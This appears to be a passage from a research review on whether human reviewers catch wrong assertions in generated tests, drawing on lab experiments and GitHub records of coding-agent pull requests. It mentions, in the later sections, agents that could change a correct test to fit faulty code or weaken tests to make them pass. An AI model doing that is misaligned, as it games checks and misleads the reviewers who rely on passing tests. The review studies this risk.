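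A few invariants fooled nearly everyone. The stack had a method that returns its top element, or the special value `null` if the stack is empty. Daikon generated the invariant that the method returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is false, because somebody can put a `null` on the stack and read it back. But the invariant matched the students' idea of how a stack should work, which didn't allow for that case either.

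### Tests made from faulty code

In their 2017 study, *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei dropped the assumption that the code was correct. They put three faults into each of two open-source C# projects, NBitcoin (which handles Bitcoin) and Math.NET (a mathematics library). One NBitcoin fault made a method that should compare two amounts of money always report that they were equal. Microsoft's IntelliTest then generated tests from the faulty code and recorded whatever the code returned as the expected result.

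The participants were 54 master's students who had taken a course on testing. Each judged 15 example tests, using the comments in the code as the specification. Their task was similar to reviewing an agent's work, since every test passed, including the wrong ones.

The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that contained a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. Students took about two minutes per test. At that rate, reviewing just the tests in a pull request with 40 new ones would take about 80 minutes.

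The students caught more of the wrong tests than the programmers in the 2026 experiment did, even though the code was misleading. Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general conditions. The students also worked in a normal programming environment, while the programmers answered a survey. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2019) added a second round, bringing the total to 106 students and four projects, and reported a median misclassification rate of 20%.

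The last column of this table gives the result of the earlier calculation for each experiment, again assuming that 20% of the assertions are wrong at the start. The result for the 2017 study is approximate because it is based on medians.

| Experiment | Material | Right ones recognised | Wrong ones recognised | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2026 | Postconditions, correct code | 74% | 49% | 15% |
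| Staats and colleagues, 2012 | Invariants, correct code | 68–91% | 41–74% | 8–16% |
| Honfi and Micskei, 2017 | Example tests, faulty code | 75% | 67% | 10% |

In the best case in the table, review reduces the ratio of wrong to right assertions by somewhat more than half, but about one in twelve accepted assertions is still wrong.

### Testers who started from generated tests

In all of these experiments, the participants were told to judge each assertion. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) gave people the broader task of testing a Java class as thoroughly as they could in an hour. The paper covers an experiment first published in 2013 and a larger repetition, with 97 participants in total, nearly all students.

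Each class contained five seeded bugs, and its documentation described the intended behaviour. Some participants wrote their tests by hand. Others started with tests generated by EvoSuite, which aims for high coverage and, like IntelliTest, writes assertions that match the code's current behaviour. Where that behaviour was wrong, these participants were supposed to correct the assertion so that the test would fail and reveal the bug.

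EvoSuite raised coverage considerably, by up to 300% in the first experiment, but did not measurably increase the number of bugs that people found. The generated tests do not fully explain this result. In the first experiment, they ran the faulty behaviour of about three of the five bugs in each class, so participants could have exposed those bugs just by correcting assertions. In a class called `Option`, people with EvoSuite found 0.4 bugs on average and people without it found 0.9, but this difference could be due to chance.

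In Fraser and colleagues' first experiment, the number of wrong tests stayed roughly constant during the hour, although they had expected it to fall as people corrected the tests. People with EvoSuite finished with more wrong tests than people without it. For `Option`, the averages were 8.5 with EvoSuite and 1.2 without it.

The results were more mixed when the experiment was repeated. The difference for `Option` reappeared, but for two other classes the groups finished with similar numbers of wrong tests. For `Rational`, a class that represents fractions, people who wrote their own tests finished with an average of 9.5 wrong ones, compared with 5.1 in the other group. Testers who misunderstand a class can also put wrong assertions in tests they write themselves.

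Participants also tended to keep the tests they were given. In the first experiment, a configuration fault stopped EvoSuite from loading a component that one class needed, so it produced many tests that expected an error about the missing component. These tests failed when participants ran them, because their own environment had the component. None of the participants remarked on the problem. They deleted some of the tests but were reluctant to discard the whole set and start again.

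Reading the generated tests took up much of the hour. For `Rational`, participants spent the first 20 to 30 minutes understanding them, about three minutes per test, before adding their own. In that group, those who wrote more of their own tests found more bugs, and those who left more of EvoSuite's tests unchanged found fewer. These are only correlations among a handful of people, and better testers may have both written or changed more tests and found more bugs.

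EvoSuite's tests were harder to read than most of what an agent writes today. One test set the name of a document's main element to the random string "MGRFCXLD" and then checked a longer text that contained it. An agent would probably use a realistic name, so its reviewers may need less time. But the participants were happy with the length and readability of EvoSuite's tests, and agreed that confirming an assertion is easier than writing one.

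## Experiments on how tests are presented to a reviewer

In the experiments described so far, people were shown the assertions they had to judge. In a pull request, the reviewer has to reach the assertion first, usually by working through files in the order the tool lists them, and then reads the test with whatever names and comments its author gave it. The file order, names and comments are all easy to change, and several experiments have measured whether changing them helps.

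### Showing the tests first

In their 2019 study of review order, Spadini and colleagues had people review code in a browser tool that looked much like a GitHub pull request. The code came from JPacman, an open-source Java project with about 2,000 lines of production code and 600 lines of test code. Of the two changes, one added a feature and its tests, and the other reorganised some production code and added a test.

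The researchers seeded both changes with bugs, such as wrong boundary checks and copy-and-paste mistakes. They also added maintainability problems, such as misleading names or documentation, which make code harder to work with but don't make it fail.

For each review, the tool randomly chose whether to show the test code first, the production code first, or only the production code. In the first two conditions, reviewers could use a button to switch between test and production code as often as they liked. The reviews had no time limit, and the instructions told reviewers to look for bugs and maintainability problems.

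After excluding people who had skipped or skimmed the task, the researchers had 92 participants. Most were developers (61%), and 62% reviewed code at least weekly. The paper's text gives the number of reviews as 154, but its breakdown by condition adds up to 182, so the size of each group is uncertain.

| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in test code | 40% | 17% | – |
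| Maintainability problems found in test code | 18% | 13% | – |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Two of the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant. People who saw the tests first found more of the bugs in them and fewer of the maintainability problems in production code.

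The text of the paper puts the odds ratio for finding a test bug at 3.49. But the coefficient in its regression table is 1.1792, which gives a lower figure:

$$e^{1.1792} \approx 3.25 \qquad \frac{0.40 \,/\, 0.60}{0.17 \,/\, 0.83} \approx 3.25$$

The raw percentages, on the right, agree with the lower number. The 3.49 probably comes from the wrong column of the table, since the coefficient for maintainability problems is about −1.25 and $e^{1.25} \approx 3.49$. The mistake matters little because the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 8. By the raw percentages, people who saw the tests first found about 2.4 times as many of the test bugs.

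People who saw the tests first still missed 60% of the bugs, and people who saw the production code first missed 83%. The participants knew to look for bugs, and the code had more bugs than real code usually does. Reviewers of an ordinary pull request may well miss more, although they would know their project better than the participants knew JPacman.

Some participants who saw the production code first may never have pressed the button to open the tests. In that case, the benefit of showing the tests first would be mostly that people read them. Spadini and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they got very similar results when they repeated the analysis using only the code that the tool had shown, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

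Showing the tests first seems to shift reviewers' attention rather than increase it. The reviews did not take significantly longer, and reviewers found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability problems. Spadini and colleagues point out that static analysers, which check code without running it, can find several kinds of maintainability problem automatically. This looks like a good trade for an agent's pull request, because static analysers cannot work out that a 100-dollar order at the shop should cost 90 dollars.

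The experiment gives less support to the idea that tests help reviewers understand production code. People who saw the tests first and people who saw no tests each found 28% of the production bugs. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The order mattered less than which change people reviewed. The odds of finding a test bug were about seven times as high in one change as in the other, while years of professional experience and experience with Java made no significant difference. Some test bugs are evidently much easier to see than others, but the published results don't separate wrong assertions from other kinds of test bug. Even so, of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how often reviewers notice a wrong test in something like a normal review.

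### Where a file sits in the list

The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues that logged which files were on the screen also measured which bugs people found. The change had five files of similar length, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the first and last swapped places. No participant knew in advance that the code contained bugs.

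One of the bugs was almost the same as the agent's mistake in the discount example. The documentation said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got nothing. The other bug was a missing `break` statement in the code for shipping costs. Without it, the program applied the British rule to a British order and then the default rule too, which doubled the cost.

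| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is significant for the boundary bug (p = 0.011) but not for the missing `break` (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the boundary bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The probability of finding it there was about 41% lower.

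They suggest that position matters more for bugs that take more effort to find. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern, and one participant looked for it in every such block out of habit. A reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation to find the boundary bug. One person who missed it said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code".

If this is right, reviewers may often miss wrong expected values in tests, because a wrong value also looks fine until somebody compares it with the request, and test files usually come late in the list. But the experiment doesn't establish that the two bugs behave differently. People found both less often in the last file, and the gap between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both bugs were also in production code, so applying the result to tests is an inference, though a reasonable one.

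Most participants didn't notice the effect. When the researchers revealed the bugs, 73% said the file's position had not influenced whether they found the boundary error.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in the history of 182 GitHub projects. For each of 756,814 appearances of a file in a pull request, they checked the next pull request that changed the file. If it included a bug fix to that file, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in the first position to 61.5% in the thirtieth. The correlation between position and missed bugs was tiny (0.02), and statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

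This is weak evidence in either direction. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in more than half of the files, which is hard to believe. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in change descriptions, and a fix could concern a bug introduced long before the earlier review. Alphabetical order also isn't random, because the late files include many tests. Programmers often edit tests when they fix a bug, so these files may turn up in bug fixes however carefully people reviewed them.

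The size of the pull request had a clearer effect on comments. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each additional file lowers the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so adding ten files cuts the odds by about 60%. An agent that adds many test files could therefore reduce the attention each one gets, even if a tool puts the tests at the top.

### Summaries of what a test does

A reviewer who has opened a test file still has to understand it. EvoSuite's tests were hard to understand, which may be one reason they didn't help people find bugs in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues. In *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, Panichella, Panichella and colleagues (2016) added English explanations to the same kind of test.

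Their tool, TestDescriber, runs each generated test and records which lines of production code it executes. It then splits the names of methods and variables into words, works out which are verbs and which are nouns, and fits them into prepared sentences. The result is a set of comments at three levels:

- a description of the class that the tests cover
- a note on how much of the class each test executes
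- an explanation of each statement in the test, including which conditions in the production code turned out true or false

The experiment had 30 participants. Seven were professional developers, and the rest were students or researchers at two universities. Each participant tested two Java classes, one with TestDescriber's comments and one without, and had 45 minutes for each. The classes, `ArrayIntList` and `Rational`, and the five bugs seeded in each came from Fraser and colleagues' experiments. All the tests passed at the start, including any that accepted a bug. The participants' instructions were to correct wrong assertions and fix the bugs.

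For `ArrayIntList`, the median participant fixed three bugs with the comments and two without them. For `Rational`, the medians were four and two. Both differences are significant, but the abstract's claim that developers find "twice as many bugs" holds only for `Rational`. The commented tests were also rated as easy to understand by 46% of people, compared with 15% for the same kind of tests without comments.

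These are large effects on bug fixing for such a simple tool, but Panichella and colleagues didn't count how many wrong assertions people found. Someone can spot a bug by reading the production code and fix it without noticing that a test asserted the buggy behavior. Asked for their best source of information, 47% of participants named the source code, 20% the summaries and 20% the tests.

It is also doubtful that the comments helped people judge assertions, given what they contain. One generated test creates an option with the description "1W|^" and asserts that its description is "1W|^". The comment above the assertion explains that the test checks whether the description equals "1W|^". If the expected value were wrong, the comment would repeat it. In the discount example, such a comment would explain that the test checks whether the total due for 100 equals 100.

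The comments about the production code may have been more useful. Readers can use a note that a certain condition was false when a test ran to find the relevant part of the class, and the description of the class helps them see roughly what it is for. This could explain why the summaries helped here, while comments on single assertions made little difference in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. But Panichella and colleagues tested all three levels of comment together, and say further work should establish which parts are useful.

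### Tests rewritten to be easier to read

Later tools have changed the tests themselves. *DeepTC-Enhancer* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) generated summaries and better names for automatically generated tests. In an evaluation by 36 developers, these changes significantly increased readability. According to the literature review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a newer tool, UTGen, combines search-based test generation, the method behind EvoSuite, with a language model that supplies realistic test data, comments and variable names.

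*Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024) takes a narrower approach, in which a model changes only the names of tests and variables. It reports that the renamed tests were about as readable as tests written by developers and still behaved the same way. A tool for improving names should not change what a test checks, but this means it leaves wrong assertions uncorrected.

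Better names could still help someone notice the error. A generated test for the discount function might look like this:

```python
def test_7():
    var0 = total_due(100)
    assert var0 == 100
```

After rewriting, it might look like this:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100_gets_no_discount():
    amount_charged = total_due(100)
    assert amount_charged == 100
```

The shop's owner could spot the agent's misreading in the name of the second test and reject it without reading any code. A name such as `test_discount_boundary` would be just as readable, but the owner would learn nothing from it. A clear name could also make a wrong rule look deliberate.

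Since readability scores can't show which of these effects is stronger, researchers would have to give people wrong assertions with and without the better names and count how many they caught in each case.

Realistic test data should also make tests quicker to check, but modern agents mostly choose sensible values already, so tools like these have less to improve than they did with EvoSuite's tests.

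A reviewer could also check tests without reading code. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, 2025) describes two tools tried out in a company. The first, AutoUAT, turns a user story (a short request written from the user's point of view) into scenarios in Gherkin, a structured English format for tests. A scenario for the shop could read: "Given a cart worth 100 dollars, when the customer checks out, then the total is 90 dollars." The second, Test Flow, turns the scenarios into scripts that a computer can run on a website.

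Users found the scenarios helpful 95% of the time, and some scenarios revealed cases that people had overlooked. Of the scripts, 60% were usable as generated, 8% needed minor fixes, 24% needed another attempt with more input, and people discarded the remaining 8%. These usefulness ratings don't show whether people would have noticed a scenario with the wrong total.

However, the design helps catch misreadings because the scenarios come from the request rather than the code, and the person who made the request can read them. Someone still has to check that the script tests what the scenario describes.

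### Asking about one example at a time

TiCoder puts a test to the user as a question, before the user sees any code. The idea dates from *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested it on people. The tool works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, and several tests.
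2. The tool runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

To choose a test $t$, the tool counts the programs that pass it, $G_t^+$, and those that fail it, $G_t^-$, and calculates a score:

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|,\ |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,\ |G_t^-|)}$$

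Suppose a model writes five versions of the shop's discount function, three with `> 100` and two with `>= 100`. All five pass a test that expects an order of 150 to cost 135, so that test scores 0. A test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100 passes on three and fails on two, so it scores 2/3. The tool therefore asks the shop's owner about the order of exactly 100. When the owner says that the test is wrong, the tool discards the three faulty versions.

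This uses a person's attention efficiently because it finds the one question that matters among many that don't. But it depends on differences between the candidates, so it can miss a misreading they all share, which is the error a reviewer of an agent's tests most needs to catch. If the model misreads the rule and writes `> 100` in all five versions, the boundary test scores 0, and the tool doesn't prioritize asking about it.

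In the experiment, 15 people each completed three short Python tasks. Nine of them came from academia, though Lahiri's later summary calls the participants professional developers. For each task, they saw five candidate programs, four of them with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced, and had to say which program was correct, if any. Each person did one task without tests, one in which they approved or rejected two tests, and one in which they saw only the inputs of two tests and had to supply the outputs.

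| | No tests | Approve or reject a test | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Of the two kinds of question, only asking people to approve or reject tests raised the success rate significantly (p = 0.001). Both kinds significantly reduced how demanding people found the task. The differences in time were not significant.

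The 84% mainly measures success at choosing the right program, which is easier than finding a wrong assertion in a pull request. Before participants saw any code, the tool had used their answers to remove one or two of the five programs, and participants also had two tests to run on the rest. People with no tests had to find all four faulty programs by themselves, and some of them checked only the ones that looked right at first.

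### When people don't see the expected answer

Fakhoury and colleagues also report how people judged the tests, though the numbers are tiny. In one task, the program had to recognise two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Both tests the tool showed were wrong. One required the program to accept "Hello_world", which has a capital letter. Everyone who saw these tests rejected them. So people can catch wrong assertions when a tool shows them one example at a time and asks whether it is right.

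Another task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. One test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and correctly expected 0. Everyone who saw this test approved it. When the tool hid the expected output and people had to supply it themselves, half of them answered 3. They presumably saw the gap between 2 and 4 and forgot to start counting from 0.

The unanimous approval was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because some of the people who approved the 0 might have come up with 3 if they had worked out the answer themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues add that if the test had wrongly expected 3, people might not have caught the error.

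When TiCoder hides the expected output and asks the user to supply it, a wrong output removes every correct program from the list. The user can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs is right. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip questions they are unsure about.

A reviewer's mistakes have different consequences in a review of existing tests. If a tool hid the expected value, asked the reviewer for it, and compared the two, a reviewer's mistake would usually cause a disagreement with a correct test, which would take a few minutes to sort out. A wrong test would get through only if the reviewer made the same mistake as the agent. That would not be rare for errors as tempting as the 3, since half of these participants would have agreed with it. It would probably be rarer for most other errors, but the experiment did not test this kind of review.

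Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on hundreds of programming exercises, using the reference solution to simulate the user's answers. After up to five questions, the first program on the list was correct more often, by an average of 46 percentage points according to the abstract. In the detailed results for the version in which the user supplies outputs, the average gain is about 33 points, and the gains for the GPT-4 models are between 16 and 22. Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound. Because the simulated user never makes a mistake, the results don't measure how well people judge tests.

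Lahiri still cited this small study in 2026. Its tasks were single functions with simple inputs and outputs, and a person could answer each question quickly. Many tests in real projects set up several objects, replace some with mocks and check a result that takes several steps to explain. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work when an intricate testing framework keeps users from judging a test.

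## Records of agent-written pull requests

Most of the experiments used short pieces of code and tests from older generators. Researchers have since studied GitHub records to see how people treat agents' tests in real projects. Agents began opening pull requests there in large numbers in 2025. Many of these studies draw on a single collection, AIDev, and share its limits.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They come from 116,211 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history), and the collection ends on 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). The subset runs from 24 December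 2024 to 30 July 2025 and adds comments, reviews and changed lines.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) attributes 21,799 of the subset's 33,596 pull requests (65%) to Codex and only 459 to Claude Code. The collection of Codex pull requests starts on 16 May 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset. About two thirds of the subset therefore comes from one product over eleven weeks.

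The data are also spread unevenly across projects. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) scored a sample of AIDev's pull requests, and 24.8% of the sample came from a single repository. Any percentage calculated over all the pull requests may depend heavily on the habits of a few projects.

Agents have changed a great deal since July 2025. Those in the FeatureArc experiment ran on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did not exist when the collection ended. A newer version of AIDev, described in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), helps only a little because it stops in October 2025. It has 71,677 pull requests in its curated table and includes a sixth agent, and Codex's share has fallen to about half.

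### How often people commented

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of the pull requests in the subset. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 22.7%, and at least one person had commented on the remaining 15.9%.

For comparison, Duma and colleagues used AIDev's sample of 6,618 pull requests by people, after removing 1,044 that bots or agents had in fact written. They then looked at the projects that had pull requests from both people and agents. The table gives their results as shares of all pull requests, and the column for other projects is the total minus these shared projects.

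| | Agents, all projects | Agents, other projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 23,980 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 74.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from AI only | 22.7% | 15.4% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any comment from a person | 15.9% | 10.2% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people commented on agents' pull requests about as often as on other people's. Only 16% of agents' pull requests got human review overall, largely because people commented on just one in ten in the other projects. AIDev's human-written sample covers only projects with more than 500 stars, so the shared projects are the more popular ones and presumably have more people available to review. The low overall rate therefore largely reflects where people were using agents in early 2025.

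The near-equality in the shared projects may not hold for comments on the code itself. Duma and colleagues counted 39,122 comments on the agents' pull requests, the same number that AIDev's table of general discussion comments contains. AIDev keeps 19,450 comments on particular lines and 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals, in separate tables. If the count left out those tables, it would not include a reviewer whose only comment was "this should be 90" beside an assertion. Duma and colleagues do say they treated pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even though somebody may have approved them silently.

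Approvals without comments probably don't explain the 61%, however. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counted both formal reviews and comments in the same subset. It found that 39.7% of the pull requests had at least one review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. Around 60% therefore had no recorded response from any other account, human or machine.

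### Who counts as the author

Counting only reviews by anyone other than the author can leave out the person most likely to have read an agent's pull request. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open them from the account of the developer who launched the agent, so GitHub lists that developer as the author and doesn't let them approve the pull request. A developer could read every line that Codex wrote and merge the change without leaving any record of a review.

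This affects the results of Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) in *On Autopilot?*, which appear to contradict those of Duma and colleagues. Gao and colleagues added 174,567 human-written pull requests from AIDev's projects and counted how many pull requests got no feedback except from AI bots or the pull request's author. They separated agents with bot accounts from agents that worked through a person's account.

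| Merged pull requests | Number | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, from a bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| Agent, from a person's account | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| Person | 140,042 | 19.8% |

Much of the gap between Codex and Copilot may come from how comments are counted. When Copilot opens a pull request, a comment from the developer who launched it counts as outside feedback, but when Codex opens one, the same comment counts as the author's own. This is a simpler explanation than reviewers ignoring Codex's pull requests while checking almost all of Copilot's. Gao and colleagues instead conclude that pull requests in the middle row, which they regard as joint work by a person and an AI, get far less scrutiny than human-written ones.

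The 79% does show that a second person rarely left any trace on these pull requests, whereas one usually did on human-written ones. The developer who launched the agent may still notice if it misreads the shop's rule, since they probably wrote the request. But nobody else seems to have looked, so a mistake or vagueness in the request itself could go unnoticed.

The two studies' results also differ for human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues found no human comment on 69% of them, while Gao and colleagues found that only 20% of the merged ones lacked feedback from another person. The samples differ, but the merged human-written pull requests averaged about five formal reviews each, so a count limited to general discussion would miss many reviews. This is another reason to give little weight to the similarity between 30.1% and 30.8%.

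### Instructions instead of comments

People wrote different kinds of comments on agents' pull requests than on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments with a set of text patterns, which matched manual labels on 96.5% of 800 comments. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix or rerun something, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests.

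The rest were mostly what Duma and colleagues call human review, a category that includes detailed criticism but also "lgtm" and "thanks". People left fewer of these comments per pull request on agents' work (4,164 on 9,616 pull requests, or 0.43 each) than on humans' work (4,128 on 5,574, or 0.74 each), even though they commented on about the same share of pull requests.

An instruction to an agent can show that the reviewer has checked the code. "@copilot update this test, an order of 100 should cost 90" is what a reviewer should write after catching the wrong assertion in the discount example. The patterns would probably class it as an instruction, because it contains an agent's name and the verb "update". "@copilot fix the failing tests" falls into the same category, but an agent could obey it by changing the 90 to 100. Duma and colleagues didn't separate instructions that show some judgement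 about the code from those that only ask the agent to make the tests pass.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that comments aimed at understanding the code, often questions, made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code but 17% on agent-written code. People may see little point in asking an agent why it did something. This matters for tests, because a question like "why does an order of 100 cost 100 here?" is a natural way to discover that the author misread the rule. Once a discussion had begun, however, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

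### Tests merged in under a minute

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) identified test files in the AIDev subset by name and counted a pull request as touching tests if it added or modified at least one such file. The share of pull requests that touched tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

Much of this rise comes from a change in which agents were active. Devin opened all the January pull requests, and the share of its pull requests that touched tests stayed at about a third throughout. By July, Codex was opening 69% of all pull requests, and 58% of its pull requests touched tests, compared with about 38% for the other four agents combined. The Codex figure had risen from 31% in May, but the data don't show a general move towards testing among agents.

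The records also show how long each pull request stayed open and whether anyone changed its tests again before it closed.

| Agent | Median time open, pull requests with tests | Median lines changed | Initial test files modified later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.01 hours | 133 | 4% |
| Claude Code | 4.15 hours | 1,736 | 34% |
| Cursor | 7.04 hours | 852 | 39% |
| Copilot | 24.09 hours | 323 | 45% |
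| Devin | 38.72 hours | 335 | 59% |

A hundredth of an hour is 36 seconds, which is enough time to open a page, glance at a passing result and press the merge button, but not to read 133 changed lines, let alone compare each expected value with a request. The students in Honfi and Micskei's experiment needed about two minutes for a single test. So it is safe to say that for at least half of Codex's pull requests with tests, nobody reviewed the tests properly between opening and closing.

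The recorded time starts when the pull request opens, but a developer may have read the agent's tests before then. For a developer working alone, the pull request may be just a convenient way to get finished work into the project. The records don't show whether a developer spent half an hour checking the tests beforehand or never looked at them.

The 4% is low mostly because a pull request that lasts 36 seconds leaves almost no time for corrections. It doesn't show that Codex's tests were good enough to leave alone, or that nobody cared enough to correct them. It also excludes corrections made after the merge.

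Devin's 59% also doesn't show that reviewers caught many bad tests. Haque and colleagues could not reliably tell whether an agent or a person had made the later changes. An agent may change a test because a reviewer objected, because continuous integration failed, or because it changed the production code and needed the test to match. In the first case, review worked, but in the last, the agent may have changed a correct test to fit faulty code.

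How long a pull request stays open depends heavily on the kind of work. Codex pull requests that included tests and were linked to an issue (a written request or bug report on GitHub) stayed open for a median of 17.87 hours. That is long enough for a careful review, though a pull request can also sit unread for that long. An issue gives reviewers an independent statement of what the change should do, so reviewers may be most able and most likely to check tests in these cases.

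Later data show the same difference in speed between agents and people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests with traces of an agent changed more lines but took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. Many of the projects are small (the median is three stars and three authors), so there may often have been nobody else to ask for a review.

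### What reviewers say about agents' tests

Reviewers who object to an assertion are most likely to do so in a comment on a particular line. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, analysed all 19,450 such comments in the AIDev subset. Only 3,177 of the agents' pull requests (9.5%) had any.

A language model sorted the comments into 12 themes. The largest was features and correct logic, with 38.5% of comments. Testing, which covers assertions, expected behaviour and validation, accounted for just over 5%, or roughly 1,000 comments. It was slightly more common in rejected pull requests (6.5% of comments) than in accepted ones (5.4%). Haider and Zimmermann suggest that problems with tests can be a sign of rejection, but the difference is small, and they did not correct for comparing many themes.

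The 5% is also approximate, because the model's label matched a person's on 79% of 571 comments, and errors at that rate could easily change the total for a small theme. Haider and Zimmermann counted comments from people and bots together. Their testing theme combines requests to add a test with complaints that a test expects the wrong value. In the samples of comments on test files from before coding agents, very few were complaints about wrong assertions.

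No study seems to have measured yet whether reviewers catch wrong assertions in agents' tests. Nobody appears to have even counted the share of agents' test files that draw a comment, a simpler measure that has been published for human-written changes. That count would be fairly easy to make, because AIDev records which file each line comment belongs to.

Measuring how many wrong assertions reviewers catch is harder, because somebody has to know which assertions are wrong. Researchers could look for agent-written tests whose expected values were later corrected as part of a bug fix, and check what reviewers said when the tests were submitted. This would miss wrong assertions that nobody has discovered. An experiment with deliberately planted errors would avoid that problem, but it would need reviewers who know the project and don't expect planted errors.

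### What the merged tests cover

Some faults in agents' tests can be found without knowing the code's intended behaviour. For example, a test may never run the code that the pull request changed. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, looked for this fault in Java and Python pull requests from AIDev. They ran each project's whole test suite on the merged change, removed the agent's test changes, and ran the suite again. The difference shows how much of the new production code ran only because of the agent's tests.

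| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| New lines covered without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| New lines covered with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |

Coverage rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but the gains came from a minority of pull requests. Many of the other Java pull requests could not raise coverage because existing tests already covered every new line. In Python, that was true of only 8% of the pull requests without a gain, while 75% had added tests that still did not cover the agent's changes. People merged all of these pull requests. A reviewer who saw new test files and passing tests could easily have assumed that the tests checked the new code.

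The coverage results call for caution for two reasons. First, existing tests covered none of the changed lines in 65% of the Python pull requests. That share is so high that some test suites may not have run fully in the researchers' environment. Second, a test can be useful without raising coverage, as a correct version of the boundary test in the discount example would be.

Poor coverage may also have little to do with agents. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between agents and people in how well tests covered the production code that a pull request changed, in the 95 Java projects they managed to build and test. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 test-related commits and likewise found that tests by agents and people increased coverage by similar amounts. The agents' tests had more assertions for their length than people's did.

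### Whether agents weaken existing tests

Milanese and colleagues have the best evidence on how agents change a project's existing tests. They compared agents and people within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. Across all the projects together, 60.1% of pull requests with agents and 59.4% of those without changed test code, but in a typical project the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%. The overall comparison hid this difference because people had been using agents mostly in projects that test less. Differences between projects explain less of the extra mocking described earlier. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* reports that agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for others. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%.

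Within the same project, the odds of adding a test were 1.5 to 1.6 times as high in pull requests with agents as in those without, depending on how the tests related to the production code. The odds of modifying a test were about a quarter lower, and the odds of deleting one were 23% to 49% lower. These results give little support to the fear that agents routinely delete tests that get in their way. However, reviewers see more new tests, which the Eclipse developer in the 2018 interviews found harder to question than edits.

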